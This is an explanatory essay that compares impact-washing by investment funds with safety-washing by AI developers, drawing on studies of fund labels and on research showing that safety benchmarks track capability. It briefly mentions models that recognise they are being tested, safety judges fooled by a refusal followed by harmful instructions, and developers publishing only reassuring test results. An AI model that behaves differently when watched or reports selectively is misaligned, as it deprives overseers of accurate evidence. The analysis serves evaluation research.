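# Impact-washing in impact investing and safety-washing by AI developers: how to test claims that have no agreed measure

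## Impact claims, safety claims and the missing common measure

Impact investing means investing with the stated aim of causing measurable social or environmental good as well as a financial return. An impact fund might lend to a company that sells solar lamps or buy a stake in a chain of low-cost clinics, and its managers report on both the good and the profit. Some funds have claimed more good than their money caused or their evidence shows. Critics call this impact-washing, after greenwashing, the older word for exaggerated environmental claims. Like impact funds, companies that build AI models now publish claims about their work. They say that a model is safe enough to release, that they tested it thoroughly, or that they will hold it back if it becomes dangerous. Safety-washing is presenting a model, a piece of research or a company as safer, or as doing more for safety, than the evidence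 shows.

Claims about social good and safety are hard to check because neither has a standard unit of measurement. Profit, by contrast, is measured in dollars, and auditors have rules for counting it.

### Who pays and who benefits

Impact investing usually involves four parties. Investors, such as pension funds, foundations and private savers, give money to a fund manager, who lends it to companies or buys shares in them. These companies, called investees, sell a product or provide jobs. The fourth party is the people the investment is meant to help. Some arrangements involve more parties. *Impact Investing Is Growing. Where Do Smaller Investors Fit?* (StartingUpGood, 2026) describes a note that anyone can buy from Calvert Impact for $20. The buyer lends to Calvert, which uses the money to finance community lenders and other funds. The buyer may state a preference among sectors but cannot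 tie the money to any of them.

The investor pays for the benefit, but someone else receives it. A household with a new stove knows within a week whether it works, while the investor has to rely on the manager, who relies on the company, and both raise money more easily with good figures. Outsiders get little help in checking those figures. O’Flynn and Higdon (2019), in *Is participatory impact investing the antidote to “impact washing”?*, point out that investors often treat their systems for monitoring impact as proprietary. The Green Climate Fund's *Climate and Money*, a summary of a 2020 handbook chapter by the fund's own evaluators, adds that bond issuers often verify the impact of their own bonds.

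O'Flynn and Higdon propose presenting an investee's annual report at a town-hall meeting, where the households it describes could confirm or reject its claims about them. They concede that local elites may capture such meetings. The proposal is a sensible check on whether the stoves work, but a weaker one on whether the investor made any difference, since households have no particular way of knowing what would have happened without the fund.

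### From money to impact

"Impact" can refer to several different things. In an invented example, a fund puts $1 million into a company that makes efficient wood stoves, and the company sells 20,000 of them in a year. The stoves sold are the output, meaning what the company delivered. A survey a year later finds that 14,000 households still cook on the stoves and that each household burns one tonne less wood a year than before. The outcome, meaning what changed for people or the world, appears to be 14,000 tonnes of wood saved a year.

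But wood use also fell in nearby districts, where the company sells nothing, by 0.4 tonnes a household, because bottled gas got cheaper. This is what would have happened anyway, called the baseline or counterfactual. Subtracting it leaves 0.6 tonnes a household, or 8,400 tonnes in total, as the effect of the stoves. Other lenders were interested, and without the fund's million the company would have sold 15,000 stoves instead of 20,000. The fund therefore caused about a quarter of the effect, or 2,100 tonnes.

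A manager who prints "14,000 tonnes of wood saved" next to the fund's name overstates the fund's impact nearly sevenfold, even though the figure is not invented. A manager who prints "20,000 households reached" reports only an output and leaves readers to guess the impact. If the company has four equal backers and each reports the full 8,400 tonnes, their reports add up to 33,600 tonnes.

Most of the problems arise when measurement stops too early on this chain. The Green Climate Fund criticizes contracts that measure activities instead of social outcomes. It says that comparing the start of a project with its end is not enough, because the evaluator has to work out what would have happened without the investment. It attributes these weaknesses to poor understanding of what impact is, the cost of good methods, and investors' wariness of anything hard to measure.

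Reports most easily skip the last step, from the company's effect to the investor's share of it. *IRIS+ and the Five Dimensions of Impact* (2019), published by the Global Impact Investing Network (GIIN), the industry's main association, lists several ways in which an investor can contribute. An investor can signal that impact matters, press a company to improve, put money into markets that others neglect, or accept a lower return for the risk. The GIIN considers signalling alone unlikely to achieve as much as the rest. This matters for funds that hold listed shares, because buying existing shares from another shareholder gives the company no new money. Any claim by such a fund to have caused what the company does has to rest on something else.

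### The size of the market

The most quoted figure about impact investing measures the money invested. *State and Size of the Impact Investing Market 2026* (Walsh, Altshuler and colleagues, 2026), the GIIN's latest estimate, puts the total at $1.76 trillion, managed by more than 3,000 organisations. The market has grown by about 6% a year since the GIIN's previous estimate, *New Estimate Sizes the Impact Investing Market at $1.571 Trillion USD* (2024).

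These figures are estimates. ImpactAlpha's *And the size of the impact investing market is $1.5 trillion…ish* explains how the GIIN arrived at the 2024 total: the researchers assumed they had found 85% of the market and raised their figure by nearly 18% to cover the rest. About $236 billion of the 2024 total therefore represented unidentified investors, which is more than all the growth since.

The size of the impact investing market does not show how much of the money does any good, or even how much of it anyone tracks for impact. *Growing Impact* (2020), from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business, put impact investing in private markets at up to $2.1 trillion. Only $505 billion of that, about a quarter, was clearly measured for its impact. That proportion may have changed in the six years since, as the boundary of the market has shifted. In a survey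 of 331 organisations reported in 2026, Walsh and colleagues found 91% satisfied with their impact performance and 71% with their financial performance. The impact may really have been better than the returns, but it is also easier to be satisfied with a result when there is no agreed measure to check it against.

### What the standards fix and what they leave open

The impact investing industry does have standards. The GIIN maintains IRIS+, a catalogue of metrics with guidance on which to use for which goal. Each metric has a name, a code and a unit. The GIIN promises that proper use brings "a minimum level of consistency" to impact claims, which is a fair and modest description.

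The GIIN's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions Avoided (PI2764)* (2021) sets the unit, metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, and the period. The organisation chooses how to calculate the figure and should describe its method, assumptions and data in a footnote. A companion metric, the GIIN's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions of Product Replaced (PD2243)* (2021), covers what the old product would have emitted. The organisation also decides what the old product was and footnotes the details. Suppose two companies sell the same stove, which emits one tonne a year. One assumes that it replaces a fire emitting four tonnes a year, and the other assumes a fire emitting two. Both follow the metric's rules, but the first reports three tonnes avoided per stove and the second reports one.

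IRIS+ also does not rank one kind of good against another. The GIIN's *IRIS+ Thematic Taxonomy* (2025) sorts impact into 17 categories, from agriculture to water, and describes itself as "agnostic" about which do more good or more harm. Its own example is a large wind farm in an emerging market, which may cut emissions, bring power to poor households and create jobs, but may also disturb its neighbours with noise and threaten birds. The taxonomy covers all these effects but provides no way to weigh them against each other, such as the threat to birds against the new jobs.

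The other main standard is a list of questions. The Impact Management Project, a forum that consulted more than a thousand people in the industry, settled on five "dimensions" that a full account of impact should cover. Impact Frontiers now keeps the list and in 2024 held a public consultation on updating it. When the GIIN matched its metrics to the dimensions in May 2019, the fit was very uneven.

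| Dimension | Question | IRIS metrics matched to it, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What | Which outcome, and how much does it matter to those who experience it? | Well covered, historically by proxies for the most part |
| Who | Who experiences it, and how underserved are they? | Well covered |
| How much | How many people, how large a change, for how long? | Many for the number of people, few for the size of the change, very few for how long it lasts |
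| Contribution | How does it compare with what would probably have happened anyway? | Very few |
| Risk | How likely is it that the outcome differs from what the investor expects? | None |

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome one cares about, as the number of clients served may stand in for better health. As one would expect, the catalogue had the most metrics where a company can count its own customers, and almost none for the step that reduces 14,000 tonnes to 8,400 in the stove example. The GIIN planned to add metrics to the rows that had few.

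The word "baseline" is also ambiguous. In the GIIN's 2019 document, it means the level of the outcome when the project began, and change is measured from that level to the present one. Evaluators generally use it to mean what would have happened without the project. For the stoves, the saving per household is one tonne under the GIIN's definition but 0.6 tonnes under the evaluators', so readers of an impact report that uses the word have to find out which meaning the writer intended.

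The five dimensions are good at stopping people from comparing single numbers. Impact Frontiers' *ABC of Enterprise Impact* describes two hypothetical companies that counsel teenagers in the same city so that more of them move up to the next level of school. Company A uses a proven method and raises the rate from 50% to 85%. Company B, which is trying out a new method with teenagers who have learning disabilities, raises it from 50% to 65%. A manager who saw only these rates would move money from B to A. That might well be a mistake, because B took on a harder task and more risk to help teenagers whom others had left behind. But the dimensions do not settle how many points of improvement for A's teenagers are worth one for B's, and the before-and-after rates do not show how many teenagers would have moved up without counselling. The Green Climate Fund says more generally that social and environmental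 returns have "no objective numeraire", meaning no common unit of value.

### What AI developers claim, and why safety has no unit

AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI make most of their safety claims in the document they publish with a new model, called a model report, system card or model card. Much of it consists of results from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A developer may report, for instance, that the model refused nearly all of a set of dangerous requests. Other claims concern the company's conduct, such as how long it tested the model, whether it gave outsiders access and who approved the release. Developers also make promises, many of them in safety frameworks, which are published rules for what they will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. They also compare themselves with rivals, sometimes in a table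 of scores and sometimes only through the tone of an announcement.

The chain from output to outcome also applies here. Suppose testers write 1,000 requests for help with a weapon and the model refuses 980. The output is the test, and the 98% refusal rate is a proxy for the outcome, which is harm prevented outside the laboratory. The baseline is what the people behind such requests would have managed without the model, using a textbook, a search engine or a competitor's product. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it. A refusal rate alone does not measure uplift, just as a count of stoves does not measure firewood use.

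Nobody has agreed on a measure of safety, partly because of the same problem that defeats the GIIN's taxonomy. "Safety" covers help with biological weapons, help with hacking, models that act against their instructions, and chatbots that encourage a distressed user, and these have no common unit. Safety also has difficulties of its own. The worst harms are rare or have never occurred, so developers cannot count them as a stove company can, in principle, weigh wood. They have to be assessed through tests instead, and a test score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. A model that fails a hacking test on one attempt with no tools may pass it on the fiftieth with good ones. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Finally, danger depends on factors outside the model, namely who can use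 it, who is monitoring it, and what safeguards surround it.

AI developers have shared benchmarks, which serve roughly the same purpose as IRIS metrics. A benchmark fixes the questions and the scoring, but whoever runs it usually chooses the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of effort. The developer also decides which benchmarks to report and what score counts as safe.

### Where the words come from

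"Greenwashing" dates from the 1980s. The stock example is the hotel card that asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet, which also saves the hotel laundry costs. "Impact washing" was in print by 2012, when Harji and Jackson used it in writing about the young impact investing industry. It has had competing names, including "purpose-washing", which Findlay and Moran (2018) used for much the same fault in *Purpose-washing of impact investing funds*.

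Adam Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" in a 2022 online post. His model was the oil company Chevron, which by one account spent little on a small butterfly preserve in California and many millions on advertisements about it. He expected that as money and attention flowed into AI safety, more people would have reason to present their projects as safer than they were. He thought this had begun, and cited a start-up that described training models to operate every kind of software as the safest route to general intelligence. Lizka Vaintrob arrived at the same word independently in 2023 and defined it more fully as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when it is not. She wrote that a company could do this by choosing whichever approach to safety was most convenient, saying "safety" when it meant inoffensive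 output, or showing off a safety team that had little power. She worried partly that a company that gets credit for safety without doing the work has less reason to do it.

AI-washing is different from safety-washing. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) defines it as exaggerating or misrepresenting the use of AI in a product or service, for example by selling an ordinary rules-based program as "AI-powered". A company that AI-washes makes its product look more capable than it is, whereas a developer can safety-wash by making a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. Elsayed's types of AI-washing also include publishing an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it, which is safety-washing too if the pledge is about safety.

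### Whether washing requires intent

Writers disagree about whether impact-washing and similar practices require an intent to deceive. O'Flynn and Higdon define impact-washing as making claims "in bad faith" without demonstrable good to support them, and Elsayed calls AI-washing a form of "strategic deception". By contrast, the only test in ACT Wiki's *Impact washing*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, is whether evidence supports the statement. The Green Climate Fund's only test is whether the results were due to the investment. In *Making a return or making an impact?*, McAteer and Lappin (2024) count misleading claims about social contribution, seeking credit for merely acceptable behaviour, and rebranding ordinary profit-seeking finance as social impact, all without a test of motive. Scholl thought that deception was typical of greenwashing but suspected that some of the hotel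 cards came from people who sincerely cared.

There is a case for reserving "washing" for deliberate deception. The word is an accusation, and if it also covers honest mistakes, it will do the most harm to those who publish the most. A fund that publishes its survey data is far easier to catch in an error than one that publishes a photograph of a smiling farmer. If errors and lies are both called washing, prudent managers will choose the photograph over the data.

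The broad view is still more useful for judging a claim. O'Flynn and Higdon's own observation about proprietary systems counts against their definition, because if outsiders cannot see how a manager measures impact, they are unlikely to see the manager's motives. Outsiders can sometimes see a gap between the claim and the evidence, and that gap misleads an investor by the same amount whatever caused it. The fair approach is to call the gap washing and to say separately how culpable it seems.

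Misleading claims differ in how culpable they are. Honest error is the least serious. The manager of the stove fund has no survey yet and assumes, based on an earlier study, that all 20,000 stoves are in use, or an AI developer's testers do their best and still miss an ability that the model has. Carelessness is a little worse, because a cheap survey or another week of testing would have exposed the mistake and nobody bothered. Selective reporting is worse again. The manager has a survey showing that 6,000 stoves are unused and still prints "20,000 households reached", or the developer runs twelve tests and publishes only the nine with reassuring results. Every number in such a report may be true. Fraud, the most serious, involves making up or altering data, as in the case of C-Quest, a seller of carbon credits from cookstoves.

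The further along the scale an accusation goes, the more the accuser has to know. A recount of the stoves is enough to establish an error. Selective reporting requires evidence of findings the manager had but did not publish, and fraud requires proof of what the manager knew and intended. A claim can also move along the scale while its wording stays the same. A manager might assume in good faith that every stove is in use, then read a survey showing that 6,000 are not. Printing last year's figure again after reading the survey would no longer be an honest error.

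## Labels: checking whether the name matches the thing

A fund manager can claim impact without publishing any figures by putting the word "impact" in the fund's name. An AI developer can similarly claim safety by filing an article under "Safety" or calling a test a safety benchmark. Labels are a good place to start checking because outsiders can do it without access to the claimant's records, by comparing the labeled fund, article or test with similar ones that lack the label.

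### Why a label pays

Managers have a commercial reason to deliver more impact only if investors will pay more for it. In *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022) tested whether they will. In 2020 they recruited 527 private investors from a Dutch investor protection group. They also recruited 125 dedicated impact investors, most of them millionaires, through impact investing networks, training courses and private banks.

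Each participant in the main experiment chose between two funds with the same past return, risk rating and type of asset. One fund also saved carbon dioxide. For a random half of the participants, it saved 0.5 tonnes per €1,000 invested, and for the other half it saved 5 tonnes. The researchers translated these amounts into trees planted and kilometres flown. They then raised the fee on whichever fund the participant preferred and asked again. After seven such choices they knew, to within €1.25, how much extra the participant would pay for the greener fund. The choices had real stakes because the researchers invested €1,000 on behalf of each of ten randomly chosen participants, following those participants' choices, and paid out the value a year later. They also paid for the carbon savings through emission-reduction projects.

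Of the 527 private investors, 219 took part in this main experiment. The researchers analysed 196, excluding six who did not think climate change was a serious problem and 17 who rejected the price that their own choices implied. On average, investors in the 0.5-tonne group would pay €42.49 extra and those in the 5-tonne group €48.78, a difference that is not statistically significant. The 118 impact investors who remained after similar exclusions were no more sensitive to the number of tonnes. They would pay €48.38 extra for half a tonne and €49.64 for five.

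With about a hundred people in each group, the main experiment cannot show that investors placed no value on the extra carbon savings. They may well have valued them at a few euros. But investors who valued every tonne equally would have paid over €400 for the larger saving, and the data rule out anything like that. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, since 95% of participants could reproduce the exact tonnage afterwards, and the 5-tonne group rated their fund's contribution to the climate as more meaningful. The method was also sensitive enough to detect a difference. When the researchers repeated it with 89 other private investors, varying past returns instead of carbon, participants were willing to pay an extra €12.82 for a fund that had beaten its rival by half a percentage point a year, and an extra €121.22 for one that had beaten it by five points.

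The remaining 219 private investors saw two green funds alongside a conventional one. They did respond to the amount of carbon saved, but only a little. They would pay €31.09 for a fund that saved 0.5 tonnes and €40.07 for one that saved ten times as much. Some saw a weaker pair, saving 0.05 and 0.5 tonnes, and would pay €28.01 and €36.89. The half-tonne fund was therefore worth about €6 more when shown with a worse fund than with a better one, so a manager could raise its price by changing the fund shown next to it.

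Heeb and colleagues attribute this to "warm glow", the pleasure of having chosen the good option. In their survey, people who felt better about choosing the green fund would pay more per tonne, but people's estimates of what it costs to save a tonne were unrelated to how much they would pay. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiments.

Suppose that saving a tonne of carbon costs a fund manager €25, roughly the price of an EU emissions permit at the time. A manager whose fund saves half a tonne spends €12.50 and earns about €42 in extra fees, a profit of about €30. A manager whose fund saves five tonnes spends €125 and earns about €49 in extra fees, a loss of about €76. Both can truthfully call their funds sustainable. Investors pay extra for a fund that belongs to the category, but the manager bears almost all the cost of saving more carbon than membership requires.

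However, Heeb and colleagues cite two experiments, by Bonnefon and colleagues and by Brodback and colleagues, in which people did pay more for investments that did more good. In both, the good consisted of donations to charity, so participants could compare it with the price in euros. If that explains the difference in results, part of the problem is the lack of a common unit, and investors might make the same comparison if funds reported their impact in money, which few do.

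Data on real fund sales also show that a name can attract money. Between 2018 and 2024, 1,834 EU funds added an "ESG" word to their names, meaning one that suggests attention to environmental, social or governance matters. *Fund names* (2025), by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, examined 1,554 such additions since 2016 among funds that can be sold to the general public. It compared each fund's quarterly inflows, as a share of its assets, with those in the quarter just before the change. It controlled for returns, size, age, carbon intensity, ESG risk rating and market-wide swings. Funds took in an extra 2.2% of assets in the quarter of the change, another 2.2% in the next, and 8.9% in total over the first year. For a €500 million fund, that is about €45 million more on which the manager can charge fees.

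Most of the effect on inflows came from environmental words, at 16% in the first year, while social, governance and "sustainability" words had little effect. ESMA counts "impact" as an environmental word, but so few funds added it that we can learn little about that word from the figure. ESMA acknowledges that an advertising campaign launched alongside a new name could also explain some of the inflow.

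A new name would be fair if the manager changed the investments to match, but findings conflict on whether managers do so. *ESG names and claims in the EU fund industry* (Amzallag, Mazzacurati and Mosson, 2023) concludes from earlier research that managers do not always adjust the portfolio. *Renaming with purpose* (Gibbon, Derwall and colleagues, 2024) covers 740 renamings worldwide and describes its own evidence as mixed, although ESMA cites an earlier version as showing that managers increasingly do improve their holdings afterwards. ESMA later introduced rules on ESG-related words in fund names, and most of the name changes that followed removed those words altogether, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA TRV Risk Analysis* (2025). Some names had evidently promised more than managers wanted to deliver.

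### Funds that invoke the UN's goals

The UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 aims for 2030 that range from reducing poverty to protecting the oceans. Many funds say they contribute to these goals. ESMA (2024) examined whether such funds hold different investments from other funds. Its analysts searched funds' names, strategies and investor documents for references to the goals and removed false matches by hand. That left 187 funds. They held €74 billion in September 2023, three times as much as in 2020, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. The analysts compared them with 14,446 funds that made no such claim.

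There is no agreed list of companies that advance the goals, so ESMA had to use proxies. For companies, it measured the share of each portfolio invested in firms that take part in the UN Global Compact, a voluntary commitment to principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. For government bonds, it used an index of countries' progress towards the goals. It also compared the figures on harm that EU rules require many funds to disclose.

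On the company measure, the SDG funds did not differ significantly from the rest. When ESMA split the other funds into two groups, the SDG funds held more Global Compact members than ordinary funds but fewer than those that called themselves ESG funds. The SDG funds did better on government bonds, holding the debt of countries with an average index score of 73.7, against 64.2 for other funds. But only 15% of SDG funds held any government or similar public debt, and on some goals they did worse. The disclosures of harm were mixed. Companies in SDG funds emitted less from their own operations than companies in other funds, but their suppliers and customers emitted over 50% more than those of the other companies. They also had smaller gender pay gaps but fewer women on their boards.

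Global Compact membership is the weakest part of this test, because it is a label too. CMS's *ESMA reports on impact-washing concerns around funds*, a law firm's summary of the study, notes that 52% of the companies taking part in early 2023 had joined since 2020, as scrutiny of business was growing. If many of them joined to look good, a fund that chose its companies carefully might score no better than one that chose at random. The test also covers only what a fund owns. A fund that buys shares in polluters to make them change would score badly on emissions, at least at first, even if the plan worked.

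ESMA's result shows that the reference to the UN's goals was a poor guide to what the 187 funds held, but not that the funds do no good. An investor attracted by that reference should ask the manager what the fund does differently. "We press companies to improve" is an acceptable answer only if the manager can name the companies and the changes.

Findlay and Moran tested funds against a definition instead of against other funds. They took self-described impact investments from a public database and checked whether each had a stated intention to do good and whether it measured the results. Some did not meet the definition, which they call purpose-washing. They also looked for cases of "retrofitting", in which managers relabel an older product, such as an ethically screened fund, as an impact investment, but found none.

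That doesn't necessarily conflict with the 1,834 renamed funds, because the studies cover different things. Findlay and Moran published in 2018, before the busiest period of renaming, which ran from mid-2019 to mid-2021, and ESMA counted ESG words of every kind, few of which were "impact". Findlay and Moran's result also depends on their tight definition, and a looser one would have cleared more funds.

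Findlay and Moran suggest two motives, though they did not test either. Fund managers want fees, and promoters of impact investing want to show that the field is growing. The second motive is a reason to be cautious about estimates of the market's size, since a generous definition of an impact fund produces a larger estimate.

In Knowledge at Wharton's *Do impact investors walk their talk on delivering social impact?*, the management scholar Tyler Wry says his sense is that impact-washing "isn't very common". He worries more that the lack of measurement lets cynical people use the impact label. Disagreement about how common impact-washing is depends partly on whether the term requires intent to mislead. If it doesn't, a fund that calls itself an impact fund but measures no impact is already impact-washing.

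A polished report is not enough to confirm that a label is accurate either. ImpactAlpha's *Style or substance?* describes an analysis in which an AI system scored the reporting of 90 impact funds. The five largest, which together manage over $1 trillion, all publish polished reports, yet their scores ranged from 26 to 72 out of 100. Across all 90, larger funds did not disclose better than smaller ones.

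### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared AI benchmarks that carry the name "safety" with benchmarks that do not, roughly as ESMA did for SDG funds. They suspected that some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. If so, a developer could train a larger model in the usual way, see its safety score rise and announce progress on safety. Such announcements may not sway AI customers the way green labels sway investors, but developers could still make them.

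Their method needs a single number for how capable a model is. They took 12 ordinary ability tests, covering such things as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense, and collected the scores of 26 chat models. This produced a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have an average of zero and the same spread, so that no test counted for more merely because its scores varied more. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted sum of the 12 columns on which the models differed most. That sum is the model's capabilities score:

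score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's rescaled result on one test, and each w is that test's weight, which is the same for every model. This single score captured 70.8% of the variation in the table, which means models good at one test tended to be good at the others. Scores ran from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the set, to −7.56 for a very small version of Qwen-1.5.

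The researchers then collected the same models' scores on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark at that level is no more distinct from capability than one capability test typically is from another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

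| Benchmark | What a good score is meant to show | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions, which researchers use to study how people might supervise AI that knows more than they do | 77.7% |
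| Discrim-Eval | It treats people alike in decisions such as loans and transplants | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It does not favour stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get round its refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" (Ren et al., 2024) found that about half of the AI safety benchmarks it examined were closely tied to general capability. It is a mistake to assume that a benchmark measures something other than capability just because it is labeled "safety". Psychologists call this the jangle fallacy, the belief that two things differ because they have different names. For example, the same questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, can appear under "science" in one paper and under "safety"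 in another.

The benchmarks in the lower part of the table passed, meaning a developer cannot raise the score just by making the model more capable. More capable models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge, so a developer who improves those scores while also making the model more capable has probably done some safety work. The method can identify a mislabeled benchmark, but passing does not show that the label is accurate. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since one that produced random numbers would pass too.

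The closest parallel to a relabelled fund in Ren and colleagues' paper involves BBQ, a test for social bias. Half the questions give the model too little information to answer, and the unbiased response is to say so. The other half supply the missing information, and the designers included them as a comparison. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for the first half and 76.8% for the second. According to the paper, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results from the comparison half as a safety measure.

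Sometimes the formula determines what a benchmark measures. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often score calibration with the Brier score, which for a right-or-wrong question is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. This score is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared gap between confidence and the actual success rate, which measures calibration. The second is the success rate multiplied by the failure rate, which shrinks as a model that is right more than half the time makes fewer mistakes, even if its calibration doesn't improve.

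Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. Its calibration error is 0, so its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B is right 95% of the time but always reports 85% confidence. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575, which is lower and therefore far better, even though its calibration is worse. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based on the calibration part alone had a 20.1% correlation. Researchers call both measures "calibration", so readers need to find out which formula the developer used.

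Like Findlay and Moran, Ren and colleagues offer possible motives without measuring them. They suggest that people assume whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, that companies want to look responsible, and that researchers want grants from funders who care about safety.

### Whether more capable models are safer

A serious objection to relying on these correlations is that ability may itself make a model safer. A model that knows more medicine is less likely to recommend a fatal dose, and one that follows instructions accurately is less likely to delete the wrong files. If ability does improve safety in these ways, scores on a good safety benchmark should rise with ability, and a high correlation is no sign of a false label. Ren and colleagues accept part of this objection, agreeing that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents.

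They reply that if a score rises whenever models grow, the next model would have scored higher without any safety research. A developer who claims the rise as a safety achievement is like the stove fund that counted wood households would have saved anyway. They add that some dangers grow with ability. The models that did best on TruthfulQA also tended to know the most about weapons, so a better truthfulness score does not show that a model is less dangerous overall.

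The reply works well against the claim "we have made progress on safety", but less well against "this model gives fewer harmful answers". A hospital choosing between two models for its patients has no reason to care whether the better answers came from safety research or a bigger training budget. How much a high correlation counts against a developer therefore depends on which of the two claims the developer is making.

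More recent evidence gives the objection some support. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study by researchers at Huawei, compared how well 32 models resisted attempts to make them misbehave. The three safest were, in order, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. All three reason in writing before they answer, and the researchers credit this for their resistance. Size cannot explain the result, since GPT-OSS-20B ranked above the larger GPT-OSS-120B. But the models came from different companies with different safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The researchers also warn that further training after the main run and distillation (training one model on another's output) can weaken a model's safety, so a developer can make a model more useful and less safe at the same time.

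### Later doubts about safety tests

The percentages that Ren and colleagues reported come from models that are now several generations old, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral. Labels can also go out of date. The researchers thought that ANLI, a test of reasoning built from questions that had fooled earlier models, might once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 it had an 81.5% correlation with capability. They recommended repeating the calculation as training methods change. The Huawei results are a reason to repeat it for jailbreaks, where reasoning models may no longer fit the old pattern.

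Two papers from 2025 raise a different doubt, about whether safety training and safety tests are superficial. Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, argue that existing training often is, and that this leaves models open to attack. They trace the problem to an assumption that a model will learn to reason about safety without being explicitly taught to. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) finds a similar weakness in the AI systems that developers use to judge whether a response is safe. Changes of style can mislead these judges, which seem to rely on loose proxies such as whether the model refused. Such a judge might approve a reply that opens with a polite refusal and then gives the dangerous instructions. The AI system that scored the 90 impact funds may have the same weakness, so its scores should be treated with the same caution.

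*Safety Washing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, brings such problems together in one framework. It defines safety washing as the systematic overestimation of language models' safety by current evaluation methods. Ren and colleagues instead use "safetywashing" to mean passing off gains in ability as gains in safety. Under the 2026 definition, safety washing can occur without anyone making a claim, because the tests produce the error.

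The mathematical part of the framework separates two reasons why a model might behave worse in use than its score would lead testers to expect. One is distribution shift, where real users make different requests from the ones in the test. The other is "structural decoupling", where the score no longer reflects the behaviour it is supposed to represent. Testers can reduce distribution shift by collecting more realistic requests, but adding more questions of the same kind will not fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

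The paper also describes five mechanisms that produce safety washing, cites published results as evidence for each, and turns the mechanisms into a Safety Washing Index, a checklist for auditors. The index could help someone compare model reports, but it would also give developers another score to advertise, so it would need the same check as any other label.

### OpenAI's use of "safety" and "ethics"

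Developers label their own articles as well as their tests. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied 424 articles that OpenAI published on the news and research pages of its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted terms such as "safety", "risk" and "ethics" by year, grouping variants like "safe" and "safely" together, and read the articles that mentioned ethics or carried a safety tag.

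| Term, in OpenAI's web articles | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Ethics | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 web articles (under 4%) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it only once. The article that used it most announced the hiring of a compliance officer, and the word referred to his previous job title at Uber. The word appeared in 31 of OpenAI's 180 research publications (17%), which include papers written with outsiders. Amzallag and colleagues similarly found that European fund managers adapted their ESG language depending on whether a document was regulated.

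Most of the evidence from Wilfley and colleagues does not support their conclusion that the results reveal significant "ethics washing", meaning the use of ethical language for reputation instead of as a real constraint. The counts show a company that almost never mentions ethics, so it can hardly be using the word to improve its image. It prefers to talk about safety and risk, which is a different fault from ethics washing and may be a loss if questions of fairness or labour drop out of view.

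Raw counts are also hard to interpret. They rise when a company publishes more, and the same word can mean different things. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, which the researchers attribute mainly to its meaning in machine learning, where a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its actions. An article can also discuss discrimination at length without using the word "ethics".

Comparing the tags with the articles' text comes closer to testing labels against contents. In July 2025, 52 of OpenAI's research articles carried the tag "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the text. The tag was therefore a poor guide for anyone looking for work on ethics. It may still have been accurate about safety, but checking that would require reading the 52 articles and judging whether an ordinary increase in the model's ability would have produced each result anyway.

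## Baselines: checking what the result is compared with

Whether a result would have come about anyway is a question about the baseline, and a short formula expresses it:

effect = observed outcome − outcome expected without the programme

Anyone with access to the records can count the observed outcome, but the expected outcome, which is what would have happened without the programme, has to be estimated or assumed, because the same child cannot both attend a preschool and miss it. The effect is the observed outcome minus the expected one, so a claimant who can choose the expected outcome can choose the effect. When the outcome is something to avoid, such as a return to jail, a good programme has a negative effect, usually reported as the number of cases avoided.

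In the 2010s, the investment bank Goldman Sachs financed two social impact bonds that show how much the choice of baseline matters. In these contracts, private investors pay for a public service upfront and get their money back, with a return, only if the service achieves an agreed result.

### The Utah preschool bond

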